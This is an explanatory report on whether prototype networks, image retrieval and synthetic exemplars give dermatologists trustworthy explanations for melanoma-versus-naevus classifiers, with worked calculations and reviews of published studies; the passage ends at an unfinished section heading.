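# Prototype-based explanations for skin-lesion diagnosis: whether clinicians can trust them

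## Diagnosing skin lesions from images, and what a case comparison is

A prototype-based explanation justifies an image classifier's answer by example. For instance, a program might label a photograph of a mole as melanoma and display beside the label other lesions, or parts of lesions, that it treats as similar. Dermatology is a natural place to try this because doctors diagnose skin disease largely by eye and large collections of labelled photographs already exist. How useful the display is to a clinician depends partly on how hard the diagnosis is without it.

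### How clinicians read a pigmented lesion

The two most important diagnoses here are naevus, or common mole, a benign growth of the skin's pigment cells (melanocytes), and melanoma, a cancer of the same cells. To tell them apart, clinicians use a dermatoscope, an instrument that magnifies and lights the skin while reducing surface reflection. This examination, called dermoscopy, shows colours and structures below the surface that the naked eye misses.

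Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, describe two steps in reading a lesion image. The clinician first identifies features such as a pigment network, globules, streaks, dots, vessels, and white or blue-grey areas, then either recognises the overall pattern or scores the features with a checklist, such as the ABCD rule or the seven-point checklist. Accuracy depends heavily on experience. In a meta-analysis of 100 studies that Pham and colleagues cite, experienced dermatologists had a sensitivity of 85.7% (the share of melanomas they caught) and a specificity of 81.3% (the share of other lesions they correctly cleared), compared with 78.0% and 69.5% for inexperienced dermatologists. Primary care physicians correctly cleared 91.3% of other lesions but caught only 49.5% of melanomas.

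Melanomas can be hard to tell apart from naevi. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) write in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* that naevi are usually symmetrical in colour and structure, while melanomas are usually chaotic. But naevi have many variants, and some early melanomas are small, lack the typical structures or look like naevi. Pham and colleagues cite an analysis of melanomas that doctors found by photographing the same lesions over time. Of these, 59.2% had not developed the conventional signs, and readers detected them only by comparing the new image with the old one. A single image of such a lesion may not hold enough information for a person or a model to diagnose it.

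A missed melanoma can kill. SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, a summary of US cancer registry data, puts five-year relative survival at 100.0% for melanoma still confined to where it began, 76.0% once it has reached nearby lymph nodes and 34.0% once it has spread to distant parts of the body. These figures compare patients at different stages, so they don't show how much a delay would lower any one patient's chance of survival, but they explain why clinicians tend to biopsy or remove suspicious lesions.

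A needless excision does less harm than a missed melanoma but happens much more often. *Impact of Patient's Age and Physician's Professional Background* lists its possible effects as anxiety, infection, nerve damage and poor wound healing. In *Meta-Analysis of Number Needed to Treat for Diagnosis of Melanoma*, Petty, Ackerson and colleagues (2020) pooled 398,549 biopsies and excisions and found that doctors performed 9.71 for every melanoma they detected. The number was 22.62 in primary care, 9.60 for dermatologists and 5.85 for specialists in pigmented lesions. These averages are rough, since individual studies ranged from fewer than 3 to about 30. Petty and colleagues also cite an estimate that the money saved by catching one melanoma early would pay for 170 benign biopsies. The estimate leaves out the effects on patients, but it suggests that the two errors are far from equal, whereas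 a plain accuracy score gives them the same weight.

Doctors confirm a diagnosis by histopathology, in which a surgeon or dermatologist removes tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. This is the gold standard, but pathologists can disagree about the same lesion. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, gave eight expert pathologists the slides of 792 lesions from eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. For melanomas that were not yet invasive, all eight agreed on only 10 of 73. All 792 lesions had looked suspicious enough for a doctor to biopsy, so agreement on ordinary moles would presumably be higher. But suspicious lesions are the ones clinicians want help with, and other pathologists might dispute the diagnosis printed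 under a reference image.

### The public archives

Most of the images come from a few public collections. The largest is the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), founded in 2013. ISIC counted 549,575 public images in the archive in 2025. *IMA++ (2025)*, which describes a related dataset, reports that the whole archive holds over 1.2 million images and that more than 120,000 of the public ones are dermoscopic.

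HAM10000 ("Human Against Machine with 10000 training images") is much smaller and is available through the ISIC archive. Tschandl and colleagues assembled its 10,015 dermoscopic images from a university department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class | What it contains | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| nv | Melanocytic naevi | 6,705 | 67% |
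| mel | Melanoma | 1,113 | 11% |
| bkl | Benign keratoses, such as seborrhoeic keratosis and solar lentigo | 1,099 | 11% |
| bcc | Basal cell carcinoma, a cancer that destroys tissue locally and rarely spreads | 514 | 5% |
| akiec | Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, which can progress to invasive squamous cell carcinoma | 327 | 3% |
| vasc | Vascular lesions, such as angiomas | 142 | 1% |
| df | Dermatofibroma, a benign lump | 115 | 1% |

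Because of this imbalance, a program that labelled every image "naevus" would be right two times in three but would miss every cancer. The shares are of images rather than lesions, and some lesions appear in several photographs. The shares are also very different from the proportions in a screening clinic. Baldi, Murace and colleagues (2009), in *Definition of an automated Content-Based Image Retrieval (CBIR) system*, photographed the pigmented lesions of patients who came for routine screening and found 94 melanomas among 20,491 lesions, or about one in 218.

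Pathology confirmed the diagnosis for 53.3% of the HAM10000 images. For the rest, Tschandl and colleagues accepted agreement between two experts, examination with a confocal microscope (which images living skin at near-cellular resolution), or, for naevi, no change over three follow-up visits or a year and a half. More than half of the naevi come from a monitoring series in which pathology confirmed only 1.2% of the images, so doctors often monitored the archive's "known" naevi without ever biopsying them. This is reasonable, because doctors should not remove thousands of harmless moles to label a dataset.

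### Prototypes, retrieved cases and synthetic exemplars

A hypothetical patient, a woman of fifty, has a brown lesion eight millimetres across on her calf. Under the dermatoscope it has a fairly regular network, except for a blue-grey area at one edge. A classifier labels it melanoma and offers a case comparison. In this report, a case comparison is any explanation that shows the user other images the model treats as similar. How the system produces the comparison determines what the clinician sees and what it is evidence of.

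In a prototype network, the comparison is part of the calculation. A neural network represents an image, or a patch of one, as a list of numbers called a feature vector. During training, a prototype network also learns a set of reference points among these vectors, called prototypes, and the system displays each one as a training image or a patch of one. For the calf lesion, the screen might outline the blue-grey edge and show a patch from a melanoma in the training set beside it. The similarity between the two is one term in the weighted sum that gives the melanoma score.

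Content-based image retrieval (CBIR) works more like a search engine. The system takes the feature vector of the whole calf image, finds the archive images with the closest vectors, and shows them with their diagnoses, which might be four melanomas, a naevus and a benign keratosis. These are lesions from real patients, but the classifier may have reached its own answer without using them, since the search can run as a separate step. In other systems, the retrieved cases determine the prediction. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, treated the retrieved labels as votes, so that four melanomas among five retrieved images gave a melanoma probability of 0.8.

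A synthetic exemplar is a computer-generated image of a lesion that the classifier puts in the same class as the query. It often comes with a counter-exemplar, a generated image that the classifier puts in a different class. For example, the clinician might see a synthetic melanoma with a network and blue-grey edge similar to the query's, then a nearly identical image without the blue-grey edge that is classified as a naevus. This suggests that the blue-grey edge influenced the classification. But neither lesion is real, so no pathologist has confirmed the diagnoses, and the label under each image is only the classifier's output. Synthetic images can therefore help the clinician understand the classifier, but they provide very little information about skin disease.

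A result for one kind of comparison therefore may not carry over to another. If six archive cases help a dermatologist, they may help in the way a page of an atlas would, which is little evidence that an outlined patch from a prototype network would help as well.

### Why doctors like the idea

Dermatologists already learn from examples, by studying atlases and remembering past patients. One standard atlas, the *Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy*, came with a disc of about a thousand images. Baldi and colleagues argued in 2009 that an algorithm can hardly mimic the experience and complex inference that experienced clinicians use to make decisions. They built a search engine instead of another automatic classifier. It compared lesions by colour and texture and displayed the 24 closest matches with their diagnoses. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology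 Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) likens image retrieval to an automated search of the literature.

A prediction such as "melanoma, 83%" on its own also gives a doctor nothing to inspect, whereas a doctor shown similar cases can judge whether the resemblance is good. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues made roughly this argument for retrieval, though a company with its own retrieval product funded their work.

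The analogy with an atlas is limited because an atlas editor chooses a picture that is typical of a disease and can explain the choice. A classifier selects an image whose numerical representation is close to that of the patient's image, and the two may be close because of the lighting or a ruler in the frame. A doctor who compares the two images will probably find some medical resemblance and may mistake it for the reason the program selected the image.

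### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is the user's willingness to rely on the system, whether stated in a questionnaire or shown by taking its advice. *Trustworthiness* is how far the system deserves that reliance, given how often it errs and on which lesions. Users can trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a good one. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, and *over-reliance* means following it when it is wrong. An explanation is *faithful* if it shows what the model's prediction depended on. An explanation can be persuasive without being faithful. For example, a row of melanomas with blue-grey edges would look just as convincing if the classifier had actually relied on the hairs on the woman's calf.

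Each time a clinician receives the system's advice, one of four things happens.

| | Clinician follows the system | Clinician overrules the system |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Correct diagnosis (appropriate reliance) | Avoidable error: the clinician rejects good advice |
| **System is wrong** | Error (over-reliance) | The clinician catches the system's error (appropriate reliance) |

More trust moves cases from the right-hand column to the left. That is a gain in the upper row and a loss in the lower one. Take some invented numbers: 100 lesions, each either a melanoma or a naevus, and a system that is right about 80 of them. A somewhat wary clinician follows 72 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. They finish with 84 correct diagnoses, 72 from following and 12 from overruling. Now add an explanation so appealing that the clinician follows the system every time. Trust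 has gone up from 80 cases to 100, and correct diagnoses have gone down from 84 to 80, because the clinician gained 8 cases and lost 12. If several of those 12 were melanomas that the system called naevi, the total understates the damage. With other numbers the extra trust would have paid off, which is why a rise in trust, taken alone, doesn't reveal whether patients are better off. (With seven classes there is a further wrinkle: a clinician can reject a wrong answer and settle on another wrong one.)

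Clinicians therefore need to know whether a comparison is faithful to what the model computed, whether it makes them more accurate, and whether it helps them notice when the system is wrong. Each of these needs its own evidence. Retrieved cases could raise accuracy by serving as useful reference images even if the classifier never used them. A faithful prototype could reveal that the model relied on a ruler in the image, and a busy clinician could still miss the problem. Average accuracy could also rise because clinicians accept more of the system's right answers, even if they accept more of its wrong ones too. Few studies have tested how explanations affect the people who use them. A systematic review that Pham and colleagues cite found 37 studies that applied explainable AI to skin-cancer images, and only three of them examined the effect on human performance or confidence.

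## How a classifier finds the cases it shows

Prototype networks reach a diagnosis by comparing the lesion with prototypes, while retrieved images and synthetic exemplars usually accompany a separate classifier's diagnosis. All of these methods compare images as lists of numbers, and two lesions with similar lists may not look alike to a dermatologist.

### ProtoPNet

Most later prototype networks modify ProtoPNet (prototypical part network). Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) developed it in *This Looks Like That*, using photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models. It learns from whole-image labels, so nobody has to outline a wing or a beak. For skin images, an archive with one diagnosis per photograph is enough to train it.

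Suppose developers train a ProtoPNet on melanomas and naevi and then give it the image of the hypothetical patient's calf. The calculation has five steps.

1. A convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over the image in many layers, turns the 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid called a feature map. Each of the 49 cells holds a feature vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that stands for one patch of the image.
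2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and every cell by subtracting the lists number by number, squaring the differences and adding them.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ln is the natural logarithm and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. For each prototype it keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, which is the best match anywhere in the image.
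5. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds the results into one score per diagnosis. A standard function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

The formula in step 3 gives very close matches much higher scores. With ε at 0.0001, a d² of 10 gives a similarity of 0.10, a d² of 1 gives 0.69, and a d² of 0.01 gives 4.61. One patch that is nearly identical to a prototype can therefore outweigh several that only loosely resemble one.

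Because step 4 discards information, a prototype for blue-grey areas would get the same score whether the lesion had one such area or five. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on models of this kind, lists among the open problems that the models cannot count matches or represent how matched parts relate to one another. This matters in dermoscopy because asymmetry and disorder, which are signs of melanoma, are relations between parts, though it may matter little for birds. A feature vector that draws on a wide area might still contain some of that information, but a clinician looking at one small patch would not see it.

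In the first of three training stages, the network adjusts its filters and prototypes together. The weight between a prototype and its own class stays fixed at +1, and the weight between a prototype and any other class stays fixed at −0.5. A penalty called the cluster cost is high when a training image has no patch near any prototype of its own class, and a second penalty, the separation cost, is high when a patch lies near a prototype of another class. Together they draw melanoma patches towards melanoma prototypes and keep naevus patches away from them.

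So far, a prototype is only a point among the feature vectors, with no corresponding picture. The next stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. From then on, the patch shown on the screen is the one whose vector the network uses in step 2. Moving the prototypes could change some diagnoses, but Chen and colleagues prove that a correct diagnosis won't change if the moves are small and the leading class is far enough ahead. This guarantee requires a large lead, about 14 points with ten prototypes per class, as in their bird experiments. For closer cases, developers have to measure accuracy again after projection.

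The last stage retrains only the weights. It pushes the negative ones towards zero because Chen and colleagues want the model to rely less on reasoning such as "this is a melanoma because it does not resemble a naevus".

### A worked example

This example uses a toy ProtoPNet with three prototypes and the starting weights. A person looking at the prototype patches might describe two, from melanomas, as a blue-grey area and irregular streaks, and the third, from a naevus, as a regular network. The distances below are invented.

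| Prototype | d² at best match | Similarity | Added to melanoma score | Added to naevus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma: blue-grey area | 0.1 | 2.40 | +2.40 | −1.20 |
| Melanoma: irregular streaks | 2 | 0.41 | +0.41 | −0.20 |
| Naevus: regular network | 0.5 | 1.10 | −0.55 | +1.10 |
| **Total (before rounding the terms)** | | | **2.25** | **−0.30** |

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Here the melanoma probability is 9.5 / (9.5 + 0.74), or about 0.93.

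Anyone can work out how much each comparison mattered by removing it. Without the blue-grey prototype, the scores would be −0.14 for melanoma and 0.90 for naevus, and the melanoma probability would fall to 0.26. The match with the blue-grey patch therefore decided the diagnosis. A prototype network is faithful by construction in the sense that the comparisons it shows are the ones that determine its output.

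The probability depends on the weights as well as the patches. If the final training stage pushed both kinds of negative weight to zero, the scores would be 2.80 and 1.10 and the probability 0.85, even though the display would show the same three patches and similarities. A display that showed only the best match would hide the naevus prototype, which lowered the probability. The guarantee covers the whole sum, so a clinician who sees only one or two terms sees only part of what it covers.

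The description "blue-grey area" comes from a person looking at a patch, not from the network. The network's calculation would be the same if the vector actually represented the hair that crosses the patch.

### PIP-Net

PIP-Net, the patch-based intuitive prototypes network, keeps the weighted sum but changes how the prototypes arise. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) designed it so that patches with the same prototype would also look alike to people. Each position in a cell's feature vector is itself a prototype, with no separate list of prototype vectors, so a network with 768 numbers per cell can have up to 768 prototypes.

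A softmax makes the prototypes' scores for each image patch sum to one, so a higher score for one prototype lowers the others. Ideally, one prototype gets nearly the whole share. Each prototype's highest score anywhere in the image becomes its presence score, between 0 and 1. To score a class, the model multiplies each presence score by that prototype's weight for the class and adds up the results. A prototype with a presence score of 0.9 and a melanoma weight of 4 would add 3.6 points to the melanoma score.

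The weights can't be negative, and training drives most of them to zero. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which compares several such models on chest X-rays, likens the result to a scoring sheet on which a prototype can add evidence for a class but never subtract it. If nothing in the image matches a prototype, all the scores stay near zero and the model can abstain. A ProtoPNet can't abstain this way because its probabilities always sum to one.

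Sparse weights also shorten explanations. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained PIP-Net to separate benign from malignant lesions in ISIC images. The trained model had 119 prototypes with non-zero weights, about 14 of which appeared in a typical image. A clinician could look through 14 patches, though probably not for every mole in a busy clinic. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026), a paper on how much of a prototype explanation is logically sufficient for the prediction, points out that the prototypes with non-zero weights for the predicted class give that class's exact score. Explaining why the model chose that class also requires the other classes' scores.

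PIP-Net first learns its prototypes from the training images without their diagnoses. The program makes two altered copies of each image, for example by shifting or recolouring it, and penalises the network when the same patch gets different prototypes in the two copies. The penalty for a patch is −ln of the dot product of its two lists of prototype scores, found by multiplying the lists position by position and adding the results. With only two prototypes, lists of (0.9, 0.1) in both copies give a dot product of 0.82 and a penalty of 0.20. If the second copy gives (0.1, 0.9) instead, the dot product is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. Assigning every patch to one prototype would also keep this penalty low, so a further penalty applies when a prototype appears nowhere in a batch of images. Training with diagnoses then sets the weights and adjusts the prototypes to the task.

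PIP-Net needs no projection, as *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes. To display a prototype, developers show training patches that score highly for it. The prediction uses the exact presence score, as in ProtoPNet. However, a projected ProtoPNet prototype is the vector of one particular patch, whereas a PIP-Net prototype is a position in the list of presence scores, and the patches shown are examples that raise its value. Several examples can give a better idea of a prototype than one, as long as they have something visible in common.

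### Image retrieval and the neighbour vote

A retrieval system usually uses cosine similarity to find the archive images whose feature vectors are closest to that of the calf image. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of vectors, so it can rank lesions differently from the distance that ProtoPNet uses. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and have a cosine similarity of 1. Their squared distance is 5, which gives a similarity of only 0.18 under ProtoPNet's formula. The developers' choice of formula therefore partly determines which archive lesion counts as "most similar".

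The system can also classify a lesion by the share of its closest images that are melanomas. If 5 of the 16 images closest to the calf lesion are melanomas, the share is about 31%. The system would then call the lesion a melanoma at a cutoff of 25% but not at 50%, though the clinician would see the same 16 images either way. A lower cutoff catches more melanomas but causes more needless excisions. Since a missed melanoma does far more harm than a needless excision, there is a good case for a cutoff well below 50%.

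The share of 0.31 depends on the mix of images in the archive as well as on the lesion, so it is not the patient's chance of having melanoma. Melanomas make up 11% of HAM10000, so 16 images drawn from it at random would contain about two, clearly fewer than the five here. But the same vote would mean a much lower risk in the screening population that Baldi and colleagues photographed, where one pigmented lesion in 218 was a melanoma.

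Retrieval guarantees that the displayed lesions are real, that their diagnoses come from the archive and that no other archive image has a vector closer to that of the new image. When the neighbours' vote is the prediction, as in the system of Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues, the neighbours fully explain the prediction, provided the clinician sees all of them. More often, a separate classifier makes the diagnosis and the neighbours are only shown alongside it.

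The search for similar images is still related to the diagnosis, because the vectors it compares usually come from the classifier's own inner layers. But the classifier's final layer gives some numbers in the vector large weights and others almost none, while cosine similarity weights them all equally. Two images can therefore be neighbours because they match on numbers that hardly affect the diagnosis. The classifier might label the calf lesion a naevus while five of its neighbours are melanomas, and the method would give no way to tell which to believe.

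### Synthetic exemplars from ABELE

ABELE (Adversarial Black-box Explainer generating Latent Exemplars) makes new images instead of searching for existing ones. It uses only the labels the classifier gives to images, so it can explain a classifier whose inner workings are unavailable.

The classifier needs an image generator, which developers train on lesion photographs beforehand. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder draws an image from such a list. A third network, the discriminator, screens out lists unlikely to yield a plausible lesion.

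ABELE encodes the calf image as a latent vector and makes many variations of that vector. It decodes each variation into an image, which the classifier labels. It then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the latent numbers, to reproduce those labels as closely as possible. The path that the calf image follows through the tree is a rule for "melanoma", such as "the third number is above 0.7". Nearby paths that end in another label are counter-rules. ABELE generates exemplars from new latent vectors that satisfy the rule, and counter-exemplars from vectors that switch to a counter-rule with a small change. It can also compare the calf image with its exemplars pixel by pixel and colour the areas that could change without changing the label.

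Anyone can confirm that the classifier labels an exemplar and a counter-exemplar differently by running both through it, but the reason for the difference is less certain. The decision tree is a simplified approximation of the classifier that is accurate, at best, for images close to the query, and a small change to a latent vector may alter the edge, overall colour and background at once.

The generator also limits what ABELE can reveal. The encoder loses detail when it compresses an image of a lesion into a short list of numbers, so the decoder may redraw the skin without its hairs. If the classifier had relied on the hairs, neither the exemplars nor the counter-exemplars would show that.

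### Model similarity and visible similarity

A clinician can accept every number in a prototype network's weighted sum and still doubt the explanation. The display may lead them to conclude that part of the lesion looks like part of a known melanoma, but the network computed only that the vectors for the two patches are close. The explanation works only if patches with close vectors share something that a person can see and that matters for the diagnosis.

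ProtoPNet's training does not require the patches that match a prototype to look alike. The cluster cost pulls patches towards prototypes of the same class, whatever they look like. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues illustrate the problem with clip-art in which children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. A network that only has to separate happy from sad can use a single prototype for both the sun and the dog, where a person would expect two, because the difference between them never affects the label. Similarly, a melanoma prototype could stand for both blue-grey areas and irregular streaks. The clinician would then see a lesion with a blue-grey edge matched to a patch of streaks, with a high similarity score.

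Some evidence suggests that such mismatches occur. ProtoTree, a related model that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to pairs of bird patches that may well look different to people, in an example Elhadri and colleagues reproduce from a study by Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues also found that people's judgements of similarity clearly differed from the models'. These results are for birds, and the agreement could be better or worse for skin. Lesions have fewer obvious parts than birds, so a bad match is harder for a layperson to spot, though a dermatologist may be better at it.

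Even when a match looks good, the similarity score doesn't show which features the two patches share. A blue-grey patch in the query may match one in the archive because of its colour, its texture, an edge or the brightness of the photograph. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes adding an explanation of what each prototype represents. Elhadri and colleagues describe one way to do this, which is to change one property of the image at a time, such as its colour, and check whether the prototype still responds. The resulting explanation is closely tied to the classifier's own calculation. A caption written by a vision-language model would be easier to read, but it would describe what the vision-language model detected in the patch.

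Retrieval has the same problem at the level of whole images. Santiago, Correia and colleagues (2023) write in *Global and Local Explanations for Skin Cancer Diagnosis Using Prototypes* that the feature vectors used for retrieval are not guaranteed to capture similarities between lesions. Retrieval may match two photographs because the same clinic took them. But the clinician at least sees the whole image, and can notice if every "similar" case has the same ruler in the corner.

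### Where the box falls

Most prototype networks use a box or a heat map to mark the matching part of the query image. This mark may be in the wrong place even when the match is meaningful.

ProtoPNet computes 49 similarities for each prototype, one for each cell of a 7 × 7 grid. It enlarges this grid to 224 × 224 pixels, the size of the image, by smoothing between the cells. Chen and colleagues then draw the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel in the top 5% of the enlarged map. The part of the training image inside this rectangle becomes the picture of the prototype, and a rectangle drawn the same way on the new image marks the region that matches the prototype best.

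The top 5% of the map is about 2,500 pixels, so a box that holds them all is at least as large as a 50 × 50 square. It may contain a blue-grey area, part of a network, a hair and some normal skin. Elhadri and colleagues warn that patches like this encourage confirmation bias, since the viewer can pick out whichever feature makes sense. Every map has a top 5%, so even a prototype that matches nothing in the image well gets a box, and only the similarity score shows how weak the match is.

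Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, make a more basic objection. The method assumes that the top-left cell of the grid describes the top-left corner of the image, but each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring positions, so after many layers a single cell can depend on a very large area. Carmichael and colleagues argue that in existing prototype networks this area is the entire image, which makes the usual boxes and heat maps misleading. A box around the calf lesion's blue-grey edge would then show which cell matched best, but the numbers in that cell might depend partly on a ruler on the other side of the photograph.

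Researchers can test whether the box has left out something that mattered by altering the image outside it and measuring how much the similarity score changes. Elhadri and colleagues describe a benchmark based on this test and several proposed fixes. One replaces the enlarged grid with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides credit for the score among the pixels. Another adds a training penalty if the score changes when everything except the part is covered. Carmichael and colleagues change the network itself to limit how much of the image each cell can draw on.

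### The defenders' reply

Defenders of prototype networks argue that a heat map for an ordinary classifier comes from a second procedure, which reconstructs the decision afterward and may get it wrong. Chen and colleagues stress that their network, by contrast, uses its comparisons with prototypes to classify images. They also report that, for birds, the patches closest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as a wing stripe or a foot. Prototypes whose nearest patches came from several classes usually showed background, and the program could remove them automatically.

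Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues reply that the gap in visible similarity is a fault of the training method and that a better method can close it. They measured *purity*, which is roughly how often the ten patches that best match a prototype show the same part of a bird. ProtoPNet scored 0.46 on test images and PIP-Net scored 0.93. Part of that difference comes from PIP-Net's newer underlying network, but PIP-Net still scored considerably higher, at 0.65, when it used the same type of network as ProtoPNet.

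It is less clear that the improvement carries over to skin images. Measuring purity requires images with labelled parts, which the bird dataset has. In their medical study, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues judged by eye that the patches for each X-ray prototype generally belonged together. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which introduces a version of PIP-Net that users can adjust, reports that even on ordinary photographs, users frequently encounter prototypes with no clear concept behind them.

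PIP-Net's method also depends on altering images without changing their meaning. Shifting the colours in a photo of a sparrow doesn't change what the photo shows, but in dermoscopy a shift from brown to blue-grey can change the diagnosis. A network trained to ignore such shifts might learn to give both colours the same prototype. Developers could choose milder alterations for skin images, but they would need a dermatologist to say which ones don't affect the diagnosis.

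The strongest argument for prototype networks is that each prototype's contribution can be calculated exactly. If the screen shows that a prototype contributed 2.40 points, it did, and no heat map for an ordinary classifier is as exact. But the contribution of a vector is of little use to clinicians unless they know what the vector represents, and that has to be tested, as with any other explanation.

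### Prototype networks built for skin images

Two related designs from a research group in Lisbon adapt these methods to dermoscopy. They address different weaknesses.

Santiago and colleagues combine prototypes with retrieval. Their network has a global branch, which compares the whole image with whole-image prototypes, and a local branch, which compares patches with patch prototypes much as ProtoPNet does. Both use cosine similarity and begin with ten prototypes for each of eight diagnoses. The global branch can in principle respond to symmetry and overall disorder, which a single patch can't show. During training, the model averages the two branches' probabilities. Afterwards, a single final layer takes the similarities from both branches and learns a weight between every prototype and every diagnosis.

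Santiago and colleagues also replaced ProtoPNet's cluster and separation losses, which work badly when some diagnoses are rare. HAM10000 has 58 naevus images for every dermatofibroma image. With the original losses, naevus images would push the dermatofibroma prototypes away far more often than dermatofibroma images would pull them back. The new method instead keeps a running average of the vectors assigned to each prototype and draws the prototype towards it. The tenth vector moves the average a tenth of the way towards itself, and vectors from other diagnoses have no effect on the average.

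A prototype in this design therefore sits near the centre of a group of vectors. Santiago and colleagues describe no projection step, so the patch on the screen represents the prototype without being identical to it, and matches what the program calculates with a little less closely than in ProtoPNet. The program also discards redundant prototypes. When several share the same training image as their nearest neighbour, it keeps only the one closest to that image, which removed about 35% of the prototypes.

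The system explains a prediction by outlining the matching regions and retrieving similar training images. It takes these images from the closest class prototype's group, so the clinician sees melanomas when the prediction is melanoma. A search across all the training images might have returned four melanomas and two benign lesions, and the benign ones would have been a warning that the case was uncertain. Retrieving images only from the predicted class removes that warning, which may make the display more persuasive, including when the prediction is wrong.

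Correia, Bissoto and colleagues (2024), in *XAI for Skin Cancer Detection with Prototypes and Non-Expert Supervision*, stay closer to ProtoPNet. Their model separates melanomas from naevi with nine prototypes for each class, and projects each prototype onto a different training image to keep the set varied. They tried two kinds of supervision to keep prototypes off rulers, hair and dark corners.

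The *mask loss* uses a mask made from an outline of each lesion, in which pixels inside the lesion have the value 0 and pixels outside it have the value 1. Multiplying this mask by the enlarged similarity map leaves only the similarity outside the lesion, which training penalises. Outlining nearly 14,000 lesions by hand would take too long, so a segmentation program produced 86% of the masks, and the rest came from the ISIC archive. Correia and colleagues acknowledge that such programs still fail on difficult lesions.

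The *remembering loss* rewards prototypes that lie close to a set of chosen examples during training. A person without medical training picked 25 patches per class from the prototypes of earlier models, keeping those inside the lesion or on its border and rejecting those on artefacts or plain skin. A dermatologist could choose examples for their diagnostic meaning, which an outline of the lesion can't show. Correia and colleagues suggest this as a next step.

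Both kinds of supervision control where a prototype matches more than what it encodes. A hair or line of ink that crosses the lesion incurs no penalty because it lies inside the mask. If Carmichael and colleagues are right that a cell can draw on the whole image, a cell inside the lesion may still carry information about a ruler outside it. The mask loss would then move the box onto the lesion without removing the ruler from the calculation.

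Correia and colleagues also changed how the model scores a match. They use the plain distance instead of its square, so the blue-grey prototype in the worked example would score 1.43 instead of 2.40. More importantly, they average the highest similarities in the image instead of keeping only the best one. They tuned the number of similarities to average for accuracy. The selected models with a 14 × 14 grid averaged 76 or 112 of their 196 cells, and those with a 7 × 7 grid averaged from 10 to all 49 of theirs. With all 49, the score measures how well the whole image matches the prototype, so no single part determines it. A box around the best cell would then mark only one of 49 contributions, but the explanation on the screen would still read "this part looks like that part".

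## Tests on image archives: accuracy, and lesions the archive does not cover

Developers can test a case comparison without a clinician. They set aside some labelled images, have the system diagnose each one or find its neighbours, and check the results against the labels. These tests are cheap to run, and they measure how often the displayed cases point to the right diagnosis, which a clinician would want to know early on.

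### How many neighbours it takes

Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues tested whether retrieval is less accurate than an ordinary classifier. They trained the same type of network on three sets of dermoscopic images, then diagnosed unseen lesions both by the network's own output and by a vote among the most similar training images. The two smaller sets contained only melanomas, naevi and benign keratoses. The largest came from a single skin cancer centre and had eight classes.

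The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system gives 1.

| Image set | Vote of 2 | Vote of 4 | Vote of 16 | Network's own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 888 images, 3 classes | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.842 | 0.830 |
| 2,750 images, 3 classes | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.806 | 0.810 |
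| 16,691 images, 8 classes | 0.791 | 0.822 | 0.852 | 0.847 |

With 16 neighbours, the vote and the network were practically level. The estimate for the vote was imprecise in the smallest set (95% confidence interval 0.776 to 0.908) but more precise in the largest (0.833 to 0.871). The vote was slightly better than the network at naming the exact diagnosis in the three-class sets and slightly worse in the eight-class set.

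MetaOptima Technology funded the study and had ties to all four authors, but the experiments did not include its own retrieval tool. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues describe the work as an exploratory pilot.

A vote of two neighbours did worse than the network in all three sets, although the drop was statistically significant only in the largest. The vote did worse partly because two images can include zero, one or two cancers, which allows only three possible scores, so many lesions tie.

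This is a problem for a screen with room for only a few cases. In the earlier example, 5 of the 16 images closest to the calf lesion were melanomas. If those five were scattered at random among the 16, a display of two images would contain no melanoma 46% of the time, and a display of six would contain none 6% of the time. A clinician who sees two benign neighbours therefore knows little about the other 14. A small display could address this by also stating how many of the 16 were melanomas.

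Accuracy also depends on the cutoff. In the 888-image set, a rule that called a lesion melanoma when at least a quarter of its 16 neighbours were melanomas caught 84.1% of melanomas and cleared 68.1% of other lesions. When the rule required half, it cleared 89.7% of other lesions but caught only 52.3% of melanomas, so a clinician who followed the majority of the images shown would miss nearly half the melanomas.

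### How often the first case has the wrong diagnosis

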